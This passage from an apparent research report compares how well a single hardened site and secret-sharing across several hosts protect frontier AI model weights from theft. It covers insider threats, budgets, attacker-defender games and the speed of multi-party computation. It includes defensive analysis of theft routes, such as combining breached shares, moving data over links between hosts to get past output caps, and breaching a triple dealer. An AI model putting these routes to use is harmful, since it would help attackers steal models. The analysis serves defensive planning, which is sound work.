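The evidence for shirking is much weaker. Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard stops an attack 75 per cent of the time, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there are no public data on how strong the effect is. He recalculated the result assuming that each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table follows his description of the three models.

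| Guards | Subtract 15 points each | Multiply by 0.85 each | Multiply by 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse at six guards comes entirely from subtracting. Bunn thought multiplying more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't find that the sixth guard makes the rest useless. He noted that Sagan accepted that the argument calls for careful thought about numbers and doesn't show that adding guards is wrong. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the one in which a single failure defeats everybody. But because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show only that they are coherent, not how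 strong the effects are in a real guard force.

### Where the warning fits a split design

The insider argument applies poorly to hosts that hold only shares. A nuclear guard can help attackers reach the material he protects, while an employee at one host can hand over only random numbers. Sagan's strongest point therefore counts more against enlarging the staff of a hardened site than against adding hosts. It does apply to people who can reach several hosts, and to a developer that adds hosts without raising the threshold. With 200 people at each host, going from 2-of-3 to 2-of-5 raises the chance of disloyal insiders at two or more hosts from 8.7 to 22 per cent.

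Shirking fits much better, because the manager of a host knows that the host's share is worthless alone and that a thief would have to breach other companies as well, which is an excuse to economise on security. How much this matters depends on the threshold. In the earlier comparison with a site at 10 per cent risk, the risk at each of the three hosts could rise from 20 to 46 per cent before a 3-of-3 design lost its advantage. A 2-of-3 design had no advantage even at 20 per cent.

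Overconfidence is a danger in both designs. A developer that trusts its secret-sharing threshold too much may accept weaker hosts or postpone refreshing the shares. At a hardened site, managers may place too much trust in their staff. Bunn and Sagan observe that organisations that see their employees as a carefully screened elite can come to believe that insider threats exist only elsewhere.

Bunn also pointed out that a larger staff can make each person more useful. A small group may not have enough people to ensure that nobody works alone, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards require three people to work together. Keeping two people present at a host around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or nine people on 40-hour weeks, without allowing for sick leave. A host with a staff of five can't do this, so the lowest headcount is not always the safest.

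He also objected to treating effectiveness as a single percentage, because guards who reliably beat three attackers may be helpless against ten. American nuclear regulators instead specify the number and capabilities of the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat. In a split design, three hosts that can each fight off criminals aren't equivalent to one that can fight off a state, because a state can attack them one at a time.

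Bunn recommended mock attacks to check how well guard forces perform. A developer could require them at every host, but they would probably miss some shirking, since people who know a test is under way tend to pay attention.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose that each additional million spent on a facility cuts its breach risk by the same proportion. The risk then falls exponentially with spending. If the developer spends its whole budget *B* on one site, the chance of a breach is

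*p* = e^(−*aB*),

where *a* measures how much security the money buys. If it divides the budget equally among three hosts, the chance of breaching each is

*q* = e^(−*aB*/3).

When a thief needs all three shares and breaches are independent, the chance of theft is

*q*³ = e^(−*aB*/3) × e^(−*aB*/3) × e^(−*aB*/3) = e^(−*aB*) = *p*.

The two designs carry exactly the same risk of theft, whatever the size of the budget. If spending the full budget on one site reduces the risk to 10 per cent, splitting it equally among three hosts reduces the risk at each to 46.4 per cent, and the risk of losing all three shares is 0.464³, or 10 per cent. The same holds for any number of hosts, provided the thief needs every share.

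This tie depends on requiring all three shares and on the hosts being breached independently. With the same spending, a 2-of-3 design would lose the weights 45 per cent of the time. If a common-cause breach accounts for 5 percentage points of each host's 46 per cent risk, the 3-of-3 figure rises from 10 to 13 per cent, making the single site safer.

Diminishing returns break the tie in the other direction, in favour of several hosts. The first money spent on a facility buys cheap and effective measures, such as installing software updates promptly, physical login keys and locked doors. The last buys measures such as formally verified chips, which cost far more for each bit of risk they remove. We can represent this by replacing *B* with its square root, so that *p* = e^(−*a*√*B*). Three hosts with a third of the budget each then have a combined risk of *p* raised to the power √3. If the single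 site's risk is 10 per cent, the combined risk is 1.9 per cent. In this model, three moderately good facilities are safer than one excellent one because the developer buys the cheap measures three times.

Fixed costs favour the single site. Every facility needs a secure building, round-the-clock guards and someone to respond to alarms before further spending does much good. Suppose these basics cost 20 per cent of the total budget at each facility. A single site then has 80 per cent left for reducing risk, while three hosts have 40 per cent between them. On the earlier exponential curve, with the site's risk again set at 10 per cent, the three hosts' combined risk is 32 per cent.

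| Assumption about spending | One site | Three hosts, all shares needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each million cuts risk by the same proportion | 10% | 10% |
| Diminishing returns | 10% | 1.9% |
| Same proportion, with fixed costs of 20% per facility | 10% | 32% |
| Diminishing returns, with fixed costs of 20% per facility | 10% | 6.0% |

When both effects apply, the outcome depends on their relative size. With the square-root curve, three hosts lose their advantage once the fixed cost of each facility exceeds a quarter of the total budget. For *n* hosts the limit is 1/(*n* + 1) of the budget, so with five hosts each facility's fixed cost must stay below a sixth. These fractions depend on a curve chosen for convenience, but with any similar curve the limit would still shrink as the number of hosts grows.

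Level 5 security probably has very high fixed costs. Besides armed guards and isolated buildings, RAND recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and, from level 4 up, vetting of the company's investors. Three hosts have three boards and three sets of investors. RAND also recommends rescreening everyone with access to the weights or to sensitive systems every six months. A single site where 50 people have access would need 100 screenings a year, while three hosts with 200 such people each would need 1,200.

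A developer can avoid part of this cost by choosing hosts that have already paid it. A cloud company or a government laboratory may have a spare room in a guarded building, and would charge only for the extra work. The developer then has to accept the security risks posed by the host's other customers and staff.

### Experts that money can't divide

Skilled people may be harder than money to split across hosts. RAND recommends that a level 3 company employ at least two dozen security staff, or 5 per cent of its headcount if that is more. At least one should have hands-on experience of operations by capable states, in attack or defence. For level 4, it recommends about 100 people, including at least ten with that experience, and a significant number of top experts who can discover important flaws that nobody else has found.

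A developer that divides a level 4 team among three hosts gives each about 33 people, three of whom have experience defending against a state. That is enough for level 3 at a small company but far short of level 4. The choice is then between four independent layers of defence at one site and two at each of three hosts, six in all. If the attacker has an even chance of breaching each layer, as assumed earlier, it would get through all four layers at the single site 6 per cent of the time and all six across the hosts 1.6 per cent of the time. But the layers at a less expert host are likely to be weaker. If the attacker's chance of breaching each of those is above 63 per cent, the single site is safer.

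Three hosts that each wanted a level 4 team would need 300 people in total, including 30 with experience of state attackers, and would compete with each other to hire them. Bunn described the effects of a similar rush at American nuclear plants after regulators ordered tighter security following the 2001 attacks. Interviews with guards and other sources suggested that some plants were overworking their existing guards, checking and training new ones less thoroughly, and holding down pay. Hasty background checks would be especially harmful to hosts trying to keep out a state's recruits.

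Hosts that only store shares need fewer experts, since they run little software and rarely change it. A shortage of experts is much more serious if the hosts run the model together.

### Games about repeated break-ins

The budget calculation leaves out the attacker's costs, which also rise when there are more hosts to breach. Researchers at the security company RSA devised a game called FlipIt to study contests between attackers and defenders after attackers broke into the company in 2011. Two players compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can make a move to seize it at any moment, but neither can see who holds it. Each player's score is the fraction of time it controls the resource minus the cost of its moves. In the game, the attacker can always get in, and the defender has to decide how quickly to retake control.

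Laszka, Horvath and colleagues extended the game to several resources in *FlipThem*. In one version the attacker must hold all of them, and in another any one is enough. Leslie, Sherfield and Smart (2015) added thresholds between these two in *Threshold FlipThem*, and looked for the number of resources and the threshold at which a rational attacker wouldn't attack.

Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, in *Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem*, then let costs differ between resources.

 

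An attacker that needs all *n* resources stays in their game only if

ρ₁/(1 + ρ₁) + ρ₂/(1 + ρ₂) + … + ρₙ/(1 + ρₙ) < 1,

where ρ is the attacker's cost of seizing a resource divided by the defender's cost of taking it back. For *n* identical hosts, this means that the attacker gives up once ρ reaches 1/(*n* − 1).

| Hosts, all needed | The attacker gives up when a break-in costs it at least |
|---|---|
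| 1 | Never gives up |
| 2 | As much as a clean-up costs the defender |
| 3 | Half as much |
| 5 | A quarter as much |

The game's equilibrium supports splitting the weights. A single site can't make break-ins unprofitable, but three hosts can, even if each break-in is cheaper than the clean-up.

However, the game measures each player's costs against the value that player places on control. If a state values the model ten times as highly as the developer does, its ρ is a tenth of what it would be if they valued it equally. A state that budgets up to $1 billion for an operation, as the SL5 draft standard anticipates, won't give up easily. Leslie and colleagues also assume that the resources are independent. They simulated players who don't know each other's costs and learn only from each other's moves. Play settled down if the attacker had reason to stay in the game but was unstable if it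 didn't, so a developer can't count on a state to work out that it should stop.

A bigger problem is that the attacker scores only while it is in control. That suits a spy who reads messages, but a thief needs to hold enough matching shares only once. The game therefore shows whether extra hosts raise or lower the attacker's costs, but its break-even points don't apply to weights.

The difference also changes when hosts should be cleaned. Laszka and colleagues found that a defender whose attacker must hold everything at once should clean its resources independently, so that the attacker rarely holds all of them together. A thief of stored shares doesn't need to hold all the hosts at once, because it can copy one share, lose access, and copy the next before the refresh. Those hosts should therefore all remove intruders at the moment they refresh, so that the thief starts each period with nothing.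 If intruders stay until the next clean-up and break-ins are rare and independent, cleaning each host at a random point in the month instead would make the thief about 3.4 times as likely to collect all three shares in a given month.

### Stopping the service instead of stealing the model

A state may be content to stop a rival from using its own model, and extra hosts make this easier. In a 3-of-3 design, an attacker must breach all three hosts to steal the model but only one to disable it, because the other two can't rebuild or run the model without the missing share.

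If *q* = 0.20 and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of three hosts is breached is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. A *k*-of-*n* design stops working when the attacker disables *n* − *k* + 1 hosts. The table assumes that anyone who breaches a host can also disable it.

| Design | Chance of theft | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| One site, *p* = 0.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 49% |
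| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The same pattern applies to insiders. If each of 600 employees has a 0.001 chance of being disloyal, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one is, and that person could wipe a share or pull out a cable. Ordinary faults also add up. If each host is down for nine hours a year, at different times, a 3-of-3 service is down for 27 hours.

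How much a halt matters depends on what the hosts are doing. If they store backups of a model that is running elsewhere, the developer can make new shares. If they hold the only copy in a 3-of-3 design, losing one share makes the model unrecoverable. If they run a service together, customers notice the halt within seconds.

Sabotage can also help a state steal the weights. A developer whose service keeps failing because one of three hosts is down will be under pressure to lower the threshold to two, or to keep a whole copy of the weights for emergencies. Either change would make theft much easier. The developer can reduce this pressure by starting with more hosts and a high threshold, such as 4 of 5, but it then has to find, staff and pay for two more secure facilities.

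## Whether the weights can stay split while the model is trained and run

So far, most of the hosts in our examples have only stored their shares, but a developer earns money from a model by running it. If secure multi-party computation (MPC) were fast enough, the hosts could run the model together for customers without rebuilding the weights.

### Multiplying numbers that no host can see

Hosts have to exchange messages to multiply two secret-shared numbers. If two hosts each hold one share of a weight and one share of an input, the full product includes host 1's share of the weight times host 2's share of the input, and neither host knows both.

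The usual solution is a triple, meaning two random numbers and their product. Each host gets a share of all three numbers before the calculation starts. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) gives the formula, which we can try on the 17-number clock with a weight of 9 and an input of 4.

| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Sum on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| Input | 7 | 14 | 4 |
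| Random number A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Random number B | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| A × B | 15 | 6 | 4 |

1. Each host subtracts its share of A from its share of the weight, which gives 11 and 10. The hosts exchange these and add them to get 4, the weight minus A.
2. They do the same with the input and B. Their results are 1 and 9, which add up to 10.
3. Each host takes its share of A × B, adds 4 times its share of B, and adds 10 times its share of A. Host 1 also adds 4 × 10.

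Host 1 gets 15 + 24 + 30 + 40 = 109, which is 7 on the clock. Host 2 gets 6 + 20 + 20 = 46, which is 12. These two results are shares of the answer. They add up to 19, which is 2 on the clock, and so is 9 × 4 = 36.

The method works because the weight is A + 4 and the input is B + 10, so their product is A × B + 4 × B + 10 × A + 40. The hosts hold shares of A, B and A × B, and both know the 4 and the 10. Knowing the 4 doesn't help either host work out the weight, because A could be any number.

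The hosts need fresh random numbers for each new secret. If they used the same random number A to hide two weights, the difference between the numbers they exchanged would equal the difference between the weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) forbids such reuse in its system for the same reason.

Many systems use a separate dealer to make the triples, so the dealer knows that A is 5. An attacker who breaches the dealer and one host can add that 5 to the 4 the hosts exchanged and recover the weight. A developer would have to guard the dealer as carefully as a host, or have the hosts make the triples together, which takes more computing and traffic.

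### Why the small steps cost the most

A matrix product consists only of multiplications and additions, which the hosts can all do in one exchange of messages. The steps between matrix products take much more work because they need other operations. Attention, the part of the model that relates words to each other, uses softmax, which finds the largest number in a list, calculates exponentials and divides. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a convenient range, divides by a square root. Activation functions treat large and small numbers differently.

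Most of these steps involve comparing numbers. A host can't tell from a random share whether the hidden number is large or small, so the hosts have to work through its binary digits together. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-host system in which one comparison takes 18 rounds of messages and one division takes 42. Two earlier systems needed 29 and 460 rounds for a comparison.

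A language model needs many of these steps. Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sigma*, counted 45 million activation functions, 131,072 softmaxes and 8,192 square roots in a single pass of 128 tokens through a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The hosts can do many of them at once, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. According to Zhang and colleagues, secure systems spend over 77 per cent of their time on these steps. Ordinary chips spend most of their time on matrix products.

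If the hosts hid only the weights and did the awkward steps in the open, they would give the weights away. Each layer of that Llama model receives 4,096 numbers per token. A host that saw a matrix's inputs and outputs for 4,096 sufficiently different tokens could calculate every weight in the matrix with ordinary algebra. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) report in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that researchers have already recovered weights from systems that shuffled the numbers instead of properly hiding them.

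### How fast MPC runs a language model

Most research in this field is about hiding a customer's question from the company that runs the model, rather than protecting the weights from theft. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that 49 protect both the question and the model, but by this they mean that the weights are hidden from the customer. The company's own server may still hold them whole. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, note that current two-party protocols let the server compute with its weights in plaintext, and the server in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) does the same. A thief who breached such a server would get the model, so these systems don't show that a model can run while its weights stay split.

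Cheng and colleagues' system does pass this test. The model's owner splits the weights among three hosts, and none of them learns the weights or the question. Cheng and colleagues say that PUMA, a 2023 system, uses the same arrangement. The table compares these two with Sigma and with BumbleBee, a two-party system.

| System | Model | Machines and network | Time | Traffic | Does one party hold the whole weights? |
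|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | Three hosts, 20 gigabits per second | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB | No |
| Sigma (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | Two machines with an A6000 GPU each, 9.4 gigabits per second | 38 s, plus preparation | 18.9 GB, plus 419 GB of prepared keys | Yes |
| BumbleBee (2025) | LLaMA, 7 billion | Two parties, no GPUs | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | Yes |
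| Mosformer (2025), not checking for tampering | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | Three 16-core hosts, 1 gigabit per second | 9.7 s, plus 160 s of preparation | 0.45 GB, plus 20 GB | No |
| Mosformer, checking for tampering | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | As above | 39 s, plus 274 s of preparation | 3.1 GB, plus 34 GB | No |

PUMA's 164 seconds excludes the time to process the prompt, while the Sigma and Mosformer figures are for one pass over 128 and 64 input tokens, respectively. These differences make the figures hard to compare. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found only one pair whose results were directly comparable.

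The 2026 results don't change these findings much. Ma and colleagues made Sigma's method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster and cut its traffic by 9 to 16 per cent, but they treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise. Zhang and colleagues split the weights between two servers and nearly halved the time by sending easy questions to smaller models, but they tested only BERT-family models, which have a few hundred million weights at most. In November, *From Models to Services* (2026) still gave PUMA's time as about five minutes per token and noted that most tests use models no larger than BERT.

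*Inference economics of language models* (2025) cites an ordinary commercial service that produced about 400 tokens a second in 2024 with an 8-billion-weight model. PUMA is roughly 65,000 times slower with a slightly smaller model. A 500-token answer would take just over a second on the ordinary service and almost 23 hours on PUMA.

Nobody has measured MPC on a frontier model. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while leading models have passed a trillion. They extrapolated that PUMA would need 27 minutes and 21 gigabytes per token for a model with 70 billion weights, and 2.6 hours and 119 gigabytes for one with 405 billion. If the time kept rising in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would take more than six hours per token. That estimate may be too high, because many large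 models use only some of their weights for each token. When Shen and colleagues made such a model 63 times larger, it took only 15 times as long to run, though this was in a two-party system.

The overhead of secure inference will probably fall. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) uses a public model to draft the next few tokens and the secure model to check them together, which saves time because the secure model takes about as long to process several tokens as one. Processing many customers' requests at once also helps. A thousandfold speedup over PUMA would give about six tokens a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot, but only with a 7-billion-weight model.

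Distance between the hosts is a harder problem to fix. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a fast local network with a slower one with a 40-millisecond delay, GPT-2 took 175 seconds instead of 17. The developer would want all the hosts in one building for speed, but far apart so that one fire, raid or corrupt contractor couldn't reach them all.

### Fast protocols that fall to two breaches

PUMA and Mosformer both give each host two of the three pieces of a weight. If the weight 9 is the sum of 14, 5 and 7 on the clock, host 1 holds 14 and 5, host 2 holds 5 and 7, and host 3 holds 7 and 14. Multiplying two numbers split this way means adding nine products of their pieces, and each host can calculate three of those products alone. Each host then needs to send only one short message, and the hosts don't need a triple.

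The disadvantage is that any two hosts together have all three pieces. A developer that chose one of these 2-of-3 designs for its speed would therefore accept a much higher risk than with a 3-of-3 design (10.4 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent in our earlier example).

Shamir's scheme has a similar limit. When the hosts in a 2-of-3 design multiply their shares of two numbers, they get points on the product of two straight lines. That product is a parabola, which takes three points to fix, so three hosts are just enough. With a threshold of three, the product is a curve that takes five points to fix, so the design would need five hosts. In general, a *k*-of-*n* design that multiplies this way needs *n* to be at least 2*k* − 1, so the threshold can't be much more than half the hosts. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests of protocols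 with far more hosts, from 11 to 63, simulated on 11 servers. But we found that extra hosts do little against a strong attacker when the threshold is about half.

Triples avoid this limit, so three hosts can use them with a threshold of three, but the hosts then have to make or receive a huge number of triples. Sigma gives a sense of the scale, although its dealer prepares a more elaborate kind of key. The dealer has to supply 419 gigabytes of new material for each pass through a 13-billion-weight model, and Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes for 70 billion weights. If a two-host design relies on a dealer who keeps copies, an attacker can steal the weights by breaching the dealer and one host.

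(MPC also makes the shares larger. Most systems store each number in 64 bits, so a 1-terabyte model with 16-bit weights becomes 4 terabytes per piece, and a host with two pieces needs 8. This hardly slows a thief, who can drop the top bits of every piece and still add the rest up to the right weight.)

Most of these protocols also assume that an intruder will only watch. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems assume every party follows the protocol, while only four protect against one that doesn't. A state-level attacker could break that assumption by replacing a host's software and sending false messages designed to make the other hosts reveal information.

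Cheng and colleagues defend against this by having the hosts carry a second number alongside certain results, equal to the result multiplied by a secret key that no host knows. If a host changes one number, the two no longer match and the calculation stops. In their GPT-2 test, protection against tampering made the main calculation four times slower and increased its traffic nearly sevenfold. It protects against only one dishonest host out of three, and an intruder in a single host can still shut down the service by making a check fail.

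### Busy links and output caps

Hosts that run a model under MPC send each other too much data for output caps to be practical. A 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so RAND's level 4 cap of 5 per cent would let about 0.7 gigabytes leave each year. PUMA's hosts exchange 2.1 gigabytes per token. If that is the total for three hosts that send equal amounts, each would reach its yearly limit after one token.

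Running a model normally takes far less bandwidth than running it under secure multi-party computation (MPC). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 16 chips running a 405-billion-weight model need about 85 kilobytes of token traffic a second. At that speed, sending the 119 gigabytes that Das and colleagues project for a single token under three-host MPC would take 16 days. The hosts therefore need very fast lines, and a 20-gigabit-per-second line like PUMA's could carry a 1-terabyte share of the weights in less than seven minutes.

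An intruder who controls a host can send anything it likes, including a stolen share. An inspector couldn't tell the share from the legitimate masked messages, because both look like random numbers. Supporters of MPC can reply that this traffic goes only to known partners and that masking keeps it from revealing anything to an eavesdropper, but masking gives that assurance only for honest traffic.

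The point about known partners is much stronger, because a share that has reached another host hasn't yet reached the attacker. The developer can leave the lines between hosts uncapped and cap every other connection, so a thief still has to get the model past a cap. This works only if the lines end nowhere but at the hosts. Hosts in different cities would probably lease capacity from a telecoms company, and an attacker who could redirect traffic inside that company's network would have an uncapped way out.

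A fast line between hosts helps a thief even if it is well guarded. Suppose that intruders control two hosts in a 2-of-3 design that holds a 1-terabyte model, and that each host is capped at sending 50 gigabytes a year to the outside world. If the hosts only store shares and have no fast line between them, stealing one share takes 20 years, because shares don't compress. With a fast line, the intruders can send one host's share to the other, rebuild the model there and compress it 14-fold. They could then get it out in about 17 months through one host, or in under nine months through both. Caps are therefore still worth having in a split design that runs the model, but they protect it no better than they protect a single site, and much less than they protect stored shares.

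### Where the whole copies remain

Even if MPC became fast enough to serve customers, the developer would still have to train the model. Das and colleagues say MPC slows the running of a 70-billion-weight model by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If it slowed training as much, a run that would ordinarily take three months would take between 250 and 25,000 years. This is only a rough guide, since training involves different calculations and can process many tokens at once.

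Dividing ordinary training among several hosts would be much faster than training on secret shares, but it wouldn't hide the weights, and the traffic between hosts would quickly exceed an output cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* puts the traffic between groups of chips training a 405-billion-weight model at 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, without compression. At that rate, training would use up a 50-gigabyte cap in less than half a second.

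Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a small amount of extra training, is a more realistic use of MPC. *VeilTune* (2026) describes a method that nearly halves the traffic of a training step by avoiding wasted calculations on padding. But the method protects only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a public model, so the base model is not secret. *PriFFT* (2025) covers fine-tuning by many separate participants and protects both the model's parameters and the updates to them, but it describes the computing and traffic required as a serious obstacle.

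A developer also has to test a model before releasing it. At PUMA's speed, one set of three hosts would need 26 years to answer 10,000 test questions at 500 tokens each, even for a 7-billion-weight model. Researchers who study how a model works have a more basic problem, because they need to see its weights and internal signals, which MPC is designed to hide.

For these reasons, developers normally do all this work on whole weights, and a split copy for customers would be an addition to the whole copy at the development site. If the chance of a breach there is *p* and the chance of theft from the split copy is *s*, and the two are independent, the total risk is

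*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*.

With *p* at 10 per cent and *s* at 0.8 per cent, as in our 3-of-3 example, the total risk is 10.7 per cent. Even with a perfect split copy, where *s* is zero, the total would be 10 per cent. Splitting the copy that serves customers can keep the service from adding much risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk at the site where people build the model.

The developer could delete the whole copy after training and keep only shares, but then it could no longer improve or study the model at normal speed. Few companies would accept that for their best product.

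### Hosts that the developer doesn't trust

Splitting a running model is most useful when the developer would otherwise have to put a whole copy somewhere unsafe. A foreign government might insist that the model run inside its borders, or a bank might want it in its own data centre. Suppose that the development site again has a 10 per cent risk of being breached, each outside facility has a 40 per cent risk, and breaches are independent.

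| How the developer serves these customers | Total chance of theft |
|---|---|
| From the development site only | 10% |
| Whole copy at one outside facility | 46% |
| MPC across three outside facilities, any two enough to steal the weights | 42% |
| MPC across three outside facilities, all three needed | 16% |

A 3-of-3 protocol removes most of the added risk, but a fast 2-of-3 protocol removes very little. If one government has power over all three facilities, it can order each to hand over its share. The hosts therefore need to be in different countries, which the customer may have wanted to avoid.

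Sometimes the customer's main concern is that the developer will read its questions. The two-party systems that failed our earlier test are useful then, because they can hide the customer's data while the weights stay at the developer's hardened site, so the developer doesn't need to send a copy abroad. Systems like Sigma would still exceed the site's output cap. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data it can't read, so the customer can send an encrypted question and collect an encrypted answer later, without a constant exchange of messages. But the site's staff couldn't read the answers either, so they couldn't check whether an intruder had hidden pieces of the weights in them.

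Another approach is to encrypt only part of the model and let the customer run the rest. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with image-recognition networks, encrypting the few neurons that mattered most for accuracy. This reduced the time and memory needed by up to 97 per cent compared with encrypting everything. But the customer receives most of the weights unencrypted, as with sharding, and the method assumes that the customer doesn't have the data to train a replacement. A state might well have both the data and the computers to do so.

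Most developers would choose trusted execution environments for untrusted hosting, because they slow the model much less than MPC does. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's H100 chips, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier tests that found less than 7 per cent. However, an outside host's staff can reach the machines, and the physical attacks described earlier need only a few minutes of access. Unextractable Protocol Models also run at nearly full speed, but without a mathematical guarantee of secrecy. MPC is the only one of these options whose secrecy doesn't depend on the chip or on how hard it is to repair stolen layers. At today's speeds, it suits small, rarely used models, such as a secret filter that checks a few documents a day.

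### Copying a model through its answers

Neither design prevents distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original model's answers, because this method doesn't require access to the weights. US agencies issued an advisory about it in September 2026.

An output cap does little to stop it, because at about four bytes per token, a cap of 50 gigabytes a year still allows 12 billion tokens of answers. The developer has to rely on other measures, such as checking who its customers are and watching for accounts whose questions are suspiciously numerous or systematic. MPC can make this monitoring harder. In a system like Mosformer, the hosts see only shares of each question and answer, so they can count a customer's requests but can't read them.
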